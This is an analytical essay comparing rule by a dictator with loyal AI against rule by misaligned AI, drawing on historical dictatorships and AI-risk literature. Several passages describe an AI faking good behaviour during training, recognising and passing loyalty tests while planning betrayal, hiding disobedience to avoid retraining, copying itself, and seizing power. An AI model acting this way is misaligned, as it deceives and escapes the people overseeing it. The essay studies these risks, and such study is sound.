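In *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), the legal scholar Veitch argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Hackers can attack from abroad, and software agents can move or copy themselves faster than police can follow. A state can't frighten an AI agent with prison. It can't inspire one either, because the agent has no feelings for the nation or the party and can only simulate loyalty. Veitch adds that the same technology will make many citizens redundant and discontented.

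His point about hacking is strong, but his argument about loyalty is less convincing. Dictators already live among people who simulate loyalty, partly out of fear. Stalin's colleagues praised him until his death and began to undo his policies within weeks. If an AI system acted loyally in every situation that mattered, a ruler would have no practical reason to care whether it was only simulating loyalty.

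The argument about punishment also overlooks that a ruler can retrain or delete an AI system that disobeys, which he can't do with people. This works only if he catches the disobedience in time, and a system capable enough to foresee being retrained or deleted might hide it. *AI Integrity* includes misaligned AI among the possible attackers because it may have direct access to the systems that train its successors.

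*AGI and Lock-in* accepts that people currently know less about predicting and controlling advanced AI than about predicting and controlling other people. But it argues that AI could eventually become much more reliable than human servants because its owners can test it so thoroughly. The paper counts a system as aligned if it never deliberately undermines the institution it serves, even if it makes accidental mistakes. A robot that waited for a chance to free prisoners would threaten the regime in a way that an occasional mistaken arrest would not.

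Secret police have long tested people's loyalty. In the 1920s the Soviet police ran a fake monarchist underground, later known as Operation Trust, to see who would join. A trick like that stops working once people hear about it. The owner of an AI system could stage a fake coup a million times, erasing the system's memory after each one and changing the details to find out what made it waver.

If a system never betrays the ruler in *n* independent tests, he can be 95 percent confident that its true rate of betrayal under those conditions is below about 3/*n*. A million clean tests would put the rate below about 3 in a million, which is far better evidence than any ruler has had about a general. But this holds only if the system can't tell the tests from a real coup. Otherwise, a disloyal system could pass every test and still betray the ruler when a real opportunity came. The hints of test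 awareness in Claude Opus 4.8 suggest that this condition may be hard to ensure.

The ruler could make the tests more realistic or examine the system's internal workings for signs that it had recognised a test. *AGI and Lock-in* also suggests limiting how much each system changes as it learns. To teach a new skill to an AI that does engineering, for instance, the ruler would look for the smallest change that added the skill to a trusted version, then test the result again. None of this requires a new scientific principle, but researchers have not shown that it would work on systems as capable as the ones the ruler would need.

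It would also take time. A dominant institution could wait, but a dictator with foreign rivals would have to keep adopting new models, often before his engineers understood them.

### The ruler's dilemma

If alignment fails, a ruler who has given AI control of his police, army and factories may lose power to it. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that such a failure would be more likely to leave misaligned AI ruling the world than to bring back ordinary politics with people in charge. Anthropic lists undermining decisions within major governments among the ways a misaligned model could cause catastrophic harm.

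The risk of losing power to AI might not deter the ruler from using it. Suppose he has a 5 percent chance of falling each year if he keeps his human enforcers. If he replaces them with AI, it has a 20 percent chance of overthrowing him immediately, but otherwise his yearly risk drops to 1 percent.

| Chance of still ruling after | With human enforcers | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 86% | 78% |
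| 10 years | 60% | 72% |
| 30 years | 21% | 59% |

On these invented figures, AI is the better choice for any ruler planning more than about five and a half years ahead. Choosing it would also risk his subjects' future, which a dictator may not care about. A ruler who expected a coup next month might accept much worse odds.

He could try to avoid the choice by automating gradually and keeping enough loyal people to shut the machines down. But those people could also overthrow him, and each one he dismissed would leave him more dependent on the AI. Years of good service would not prove the AI loyal, because a disloyal system with no chance of winning would have reason to behave just like a loyal one.

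If alignment succeeds, a ruler with AI servants would not face the disloyalty that has ended so many dictatorships. His guards would not defect when a crowd grew, and his officials would not start seeking favor with his heir. Researchers who learn to make AI reliably obedient could therefore help a tyrant as much as anybody else, unless the systems also refuse to help someone seize or keep power illegally. Those refusals would have to be in place before the ruler controlled the engineers who could remove them.

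## Human tyranny and misaligned AI compared

If a ruler's AI systems took power from him, his subjects would be ruled by a misaligned AI instead of a dictator. The AI would probably be harder to remove, because dictators die and their helpers defect. But a dictator with good enough AI would have fewer of these weaknesses, so at some level of automation he might be just as hard to remove.

### What counts as recovery

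*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) compares a sudden AI takeover with the Chilean coup of September 1973, in which the armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende and ended 46 years of democratic rule. The paper uses the coup as an example of a loss of control that is hard to prevent and hard to reverse.

Chileans eventually reversed the dictatorship of General Augusto Pinochet. In October 1988 he lost a plebiscite on whether he should stay in power. That night he asked the rest of the junta for emergency powers, but they refused, and an elected president took office in March 1990. Pinochet commanded the army until 1998, and Chile did not abolish the unelected seats in the Senate or let presidents dismiss the heads of the armed forces until a reform in 2005. The return to democracy could not undo the killing of more than 3,000 people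 under the dictatorship.

To be exact, recoverability must therefore be defined as the chance, *R*(*G*, *C*, *T*), that a particular group *G* reaches a particular condition *C* within *T* years of the catastrophe. Within 20 years of the 1973 coup, Chileans had recovered an elected government but not full civilian control of the army.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists three things people need to keep: their existence, enough of their civilisation, and meaningful agency, roughly the ability to shape their own future. A well-fed population under a dictator nobody could remove would lack only agency. The paper also warns that people who have lacked agency for a finite period may still regain it. North Koreans have lived under the Kims for 78 years, for example, but that doesn't prove that their grandchildren will live under them too.

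Whether recovery is possible can depend on which group is meant. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill estimates that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not build a civilisation before Earth became uninhabitable. Civilisation would then recover without humanity. The time limit also matters, since a tyranny that ended after a century would be a temporary setback for the country but a permanent one for nearly everybody alive when it began. The most useful question for comparing dictators with AI is whether people or their descendants ever regain the power to choose and remove their rulers.

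*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also cautions against judging a safety measure only by the chance of recovery after a catastrophe. Suppose ten of every 100 possible futures contain a takeover, and people later recover from eight of the ten. If a new law prevents six of those eight, the chance of recovering from a takeover falls from 80 percent to 50 percent, even though the law prevented six takeovers and made none of the others permanent.

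### Disasters that pass and adversaries that stay

The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people between 1347 and 1351. Plague kept returning for centuries, but it did not single out the people who were rebuilding, and Europe's population eventually recovered. But a regime watches for attempts at recovery and acts against them. After the 1989 protests, China's leaders strengthened the People's Armed Police, partly to avoid sending the army against crowds again.

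An adversary that learns can greatly reduce the chance of recovery. Suppose each uprising against a regime has a 5 percent chance of success. If that chance never changes, there is a 92 percent chance that at least one of 50 uprisings succeeds. If the regime learns enough from each failure to halve the next uprising's chance, the chance that any uprising ever succeeds is under 10 percent, no matter how many are attempted. The regime's opponents also learn, so the chance of success might fall more slowly with each uprising, or even rise.

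A misaligned AI is the extreme case because it might resist recovery more capably than any regime and never stop. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, gives the usual account of how one could take power. AI systems with their own goals may prefer a world they control, and a clever one could fake good behaviour during training and wait. Once in power, it would not age, and it could store copies of itself around the world. With enough robots, it would not need human workers, and if the methods in *AGI and Lock-in* worked for it, it could pursue one goal indefinitely.

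Some catastrophes caused by AI would leave no such adversary behind. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that a single action by an AI can start a process that continues without it. If an AI released a deadly virus and then stopped working, the survivors could rebuild as Europeans did after the plague. But MacAskill thinks an AI that disempowered or killed humanity would probably then build a growing civilisation of its own. That would leave little room for human survivors, or for a newly evolved species, to start again.

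Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual disempowerment in which people lose influence as AI replaces their work, without any adversary seizing power. People would have no tyrant to overthrow, but a country that went back to relying on human workers would fall behind its rivals. Competition could therefore keep people from regaining influence without anyone intending it.

### The comparison by property

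| Property | Human ruler with loyal AI | Misaligned AI with no master |
|---|---|---|
| Mortality | Ages and dies unless technology prevents it | Does not age, and can keep spare copies |
| Unity of purpose | Ruler, heirs and engineers want different things | Copies may share a goal, but separate systems may not |
| Stability of goals | Can change with age, mood or argument | Could stay fixed, but might drift as it learns |
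| Need for human help | Shrinks as automation advances | None once machines can build and repair machines |
| Self-improvement | Has to adopt new AI and trust it | Can design better AI, but has to trust it too |
| Survival of subjects | Usually wants people to rule | Spares people only if its goals favour it |
| Persuasion and bargaining | Can feel fear, vanity or remorse | Accepts only what serves its goals |

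Several of these differences may be smaller than they look. Human goals change with hunger, age, social pressure and new ideas, and *AGI and Lock-in* argues that developers who understood how an AI acquires its goals could remove many of these causes of change. But MacAskill expects that people, especially those who exist as software, will eventually be able to edit their own beliefs and desires. A religious zealot could make his faith immune to evidence, and a dictator who feared becoming lenient could protect his wish to rule from change.

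A misaligned AI would also have an alignment problem. To stay ahead of any rivals, it would have to build more capable systems, which might not share its goals. It would have acquired those goals by accident and might not know exactly what they were. It could avoid the problem by not improving itself, but only if it had no rivals. *AGI and Lock-in* deliberately leaves aside whether stable institutions would be possible after an AI takeover.

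A misaligned AI might well have rivals. If many AI systems with different goals took power together, no outside authority would enforce bargains among them. Svolik describes the same problem for dictators and their allies. AI systems might handle it better than people do, for instance by jointly building another system to enforce a compromise. If they failed, people might be able to side with one AI system against another, provided people still had something to offer.

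Even a dictator who wants subjects may kill many of them. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's people in four years, according to 80,000 Hours. An institution that needed no human help could in principle replace its entire population with loyal AI, though staying in power would require far less, according to *AGI and Lock-in*. A misaligned AI might kill people because they could threaten it or because it wanted their land and energy. It might also spare them if it had to give up very little to do so.

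Dictators sometimes give up power in return for safety. In February 1986, after part of the army had defected, Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines let the Americans fly him out, and he spent the rest of his life in Hawaii. An AI would have no use for a comfortable exile. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) asks what else might restrain a misaligned superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human. It first considers an AI that people can punish, then one that is too strong to punish but still competes with other AIs for what people produce. It then considers an AI with no rivals and, in the bleakest case, one that also has no long-term stake in humanity's future.

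An AI that does have such a stake may gain by keeping people alive. Suppose people produce 100 a year, and the AI can take 60 of that each year without making them stop working. If it discounts future income at 5 percent a year, that income is worth about 1,200 today, far more than it would get by seizing 100 once and letting everyone starve. But if it could use the same land and energy to produce 80 a year by itself, it would gain more by removing the people. Their bargaining power therefore depends on producing something the AI can't make with fewer resources. They would face the same problem under a dictator who had automated the economy.

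### Four levels of automation

A dictator with today's AI can search people's messages and recognise their faces, but he still needs people to make arrests, shoot protesters and keep the power stations running. His opponents can hope for a coup, a mutiny, a strike, a lost war or his death. They have a fair chance of seeing the regime fall within a few decades. They are less likely to end up free, because another autocracy often follows.

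If a ruler automates his army, mutinies and uprisings become much less dangerous to him. Davidson told the podcast AXRP that a president with a robot army would probably avoid shooting many people, because he would still want to look legitimate. He would have drones send protesters home and would ignore the courts a little more each year, until everyone understood that nothing could stop him. The ruler's opponents could still seek help from his foreign enemies or from the people who run the machines, or try to persuade, frighten or kill him.

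He would also still age, so someone else would eventually have to take command of the machines. A permanent regime would have to survive every such handover.

A ruler could try to end handovers of power by leaving instructions for his AI to carry out forever. 80,000 Hours imagines an AI with full control of the state's military, surveillance and cybersecurity that goes on pursuing a dictator's goals long after his death. The regime would then no longer depend on living people, who might relent, take bribes or die. A human tyranny of this kind could become as persistent as a misaligned AI, as long as it needed no human workers and had no foreign rival strong enough to defeat it. If the ruler's heirs could still change the instructions, their quarrels and changes of heart would threaten the regime as before.

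The weakest point of a regime enforced by AI would probably be the AI's instructions. An order to protect the party or punish treason depends on what those words mean, and *AGI and Lock-in* warns that a goal could change unpredictably if the concepts behind it shifted. Opponents might also find a loophole. If the AI had orders to obey the ruler's lawful descendants, for example, they could forge a family tree. The paper suggests that a cautious institution could choose a safe but imperfect option in doubtful cases and keep its AI systems away from any argument known to confuse them. That would make the AI harder to trick, but also slower to respond to a danger the ruler had not foreseen.

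A misaligned AI with no human master would leave no loophole for heirs to exploit, because it would not be trying to obey anyone. People could still exploit faults in its software, conflicts between its systems or, early on, its need for factories and power stations it did not yet control. Misalignment would not in itself make an AI last longer, since an AI can pursue a goal its makers intended as persistently as one they did not. A dead dictator's AI might be more durable than a misaligned one if his engineers had spent decades testing it for drift.

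The larger difference is whether anyone would be left to recover. A dictator's instructions would probably require subjects, so some people would still be alive if the system broke down after 10,000 years. If a misaligned AI had killed everyone, humanity could not recover even if the AI broke down a week later. A human tyranny can therefore last as long as a misaligned AI and still leave a much better chance of recovery.

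People might not be able to tell whether a human dictator or a misaligned AI ruled them. A misaligned AI could keep a dictator in office for as long as he was useful to it, for example in dealing with foreign governments, and he might believe the whole time that he was in charge.

### Which would be worse?

Davidson told AXRP that AI-enabled coups are perhaps second only to AI takeover in importance, and that additional work on coups is worth more because so few people do it. He ranks coups this high partly because of their likelihood, since many people want power and the heads of governments and AI companies will be well placed to use AI to get more of it. The Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* (2025) puts the chance of AI-enabled coups over the next 30 years at 10 percent.

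Clare's estimate of about 0.3 percent in a century is much lower, but it is for stable totalitarianism rather than an AI-enabled coup. If the 10 percent figure held for every 30-year period, the chance of at least one such coup in a century would be about 30 percent. Both estimates could then be right if roughly one coup in a hundred led to permanent rule. The share would be smaller if existing dictatorships could also become permanent. Davidson might put it higher, since he finds it easy to imagine the new rulers staying in power for a very long time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports only that leading experts consider the risk of AI takeover substantial.

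Clare ranks stable totalitarianism below some other catastrophes because it seems less likely, but he does not think it would be milder. 80,000 Hours says it could be as bad as extinction or worse, because millions or billions of people would be trapped with very little hope. AI systems could be trapped too, if they turned out to deserve moral concern and the regime gave them no protection.

A human ruler might also be crueller than an AI. MacAskill thinks that the people most likely to become global dictators are more sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative and psychopathic than average, and that some might torture their enemies for entertainment. A misaligned AI seeking, say, more computing power would have no reason to do that, though it might cause suffering through indifference. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) considers it plausible that no human can be trusted with the power that a fully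 aligned AGI would give them.

Davidson has argued that a takeover by one person might be worse than a takeover by AI. Developers train AI models to be honest, patient and helpful, so an AI could have better values than the sort of person who seizes absolute power. The main difficulty with this argument is that if an AI did seize power, its training would have failed in at least one important way.

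Others expect a human ruler to soften over time. Past tyrants were often cruel for practical reasons, such as extracting wealth or frightening people who might overthrow and kill them. A ruler with perfectly loyal AI would be safe, and so rich that he could make everyone comfortable for a tiny share of what he owned. Most people feel at least some goodwill towards strangers. On this view, most rulers with centuries to think about it would eventually treat their subjects well.

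History only partly supports this hope. King Leopold II ruled Belgium under a constitution, but he ruled the Congo as his private property, and his agents took hostages, killed and mutilated to force the Congolese to collect rubber. An optimist can reply that a ruler with robots would not need forced labour. But Stalin began the Great Terror after defeating his main rivals, and Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that repression tends to rise towards the end of long reigns. None of these rulers was as safe as one with perfectly loyal machines would be, so the evidence can't settle the question.

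*Persistent Path-Dependence* accepts that a global dictator might reflect on his values or give up power. But MacAskill thinks extensive reflection would be less likely under a dictatorship, because moral progress often depends on open debate, and a dictator could avoid hearing opposing views, including any his AI could offer. An AI ruler might also change its values. *AGI and Lock-in* mentions the possibility that all institutions that think hard enough about philosophy would end up behaving similarly, whatever their original values. This would not help if the ruler, human or AI, refused to do that thinking.

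Any long-term comparison also requires judging how valuable an AI civilisation would be. It might contain nothing of value, or a great many minds whose lives go well. MacAskill suspects that most of his readers would rate it below a human civilisation, but he argues that futures under human control also vary enormously in value.

A regime that is worse per year can do less harm in total if it ends sooner. Suppose a sadistic human tyranny is ten times as bad per year as rule by an indifferent AI, but lasts 300 years while the AI rules for a million. The AI would then do more than 300 times as much harm in total. The human tyranny would be worse if it lasted as long as the AI's rule, or if only the next few centuries mattered.

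If human tyranny is the lesser evil, preventing it might seem a mistake. Suppose tyranny would destroy a tenth of the future's value and an AI takeover all of it, and that AI has a 15 percent chance of taking over if nobody stages a coup. A dictator who ended the race to build more powerful AI, and so made an AI takeover impossible, would reduce the expected loss from 15 percent to 10 percent.

This reasoning fails if the coup itself might put AI in power. Most people would oppose the plotters, so the plotters would have few human staff to supervise their AI and would have to trust it. If the AI had a 10 percent chance of keeping power for itself, the expected loss from a coup would be 19 percent. With these made-up numbers, a coup would be the lesser evil only if that chance were below about 6 percent. A coup in one country would also not stop its foreign rivals from building more powerful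 AI, unless the new ruler was already far enough ahead to stop them.
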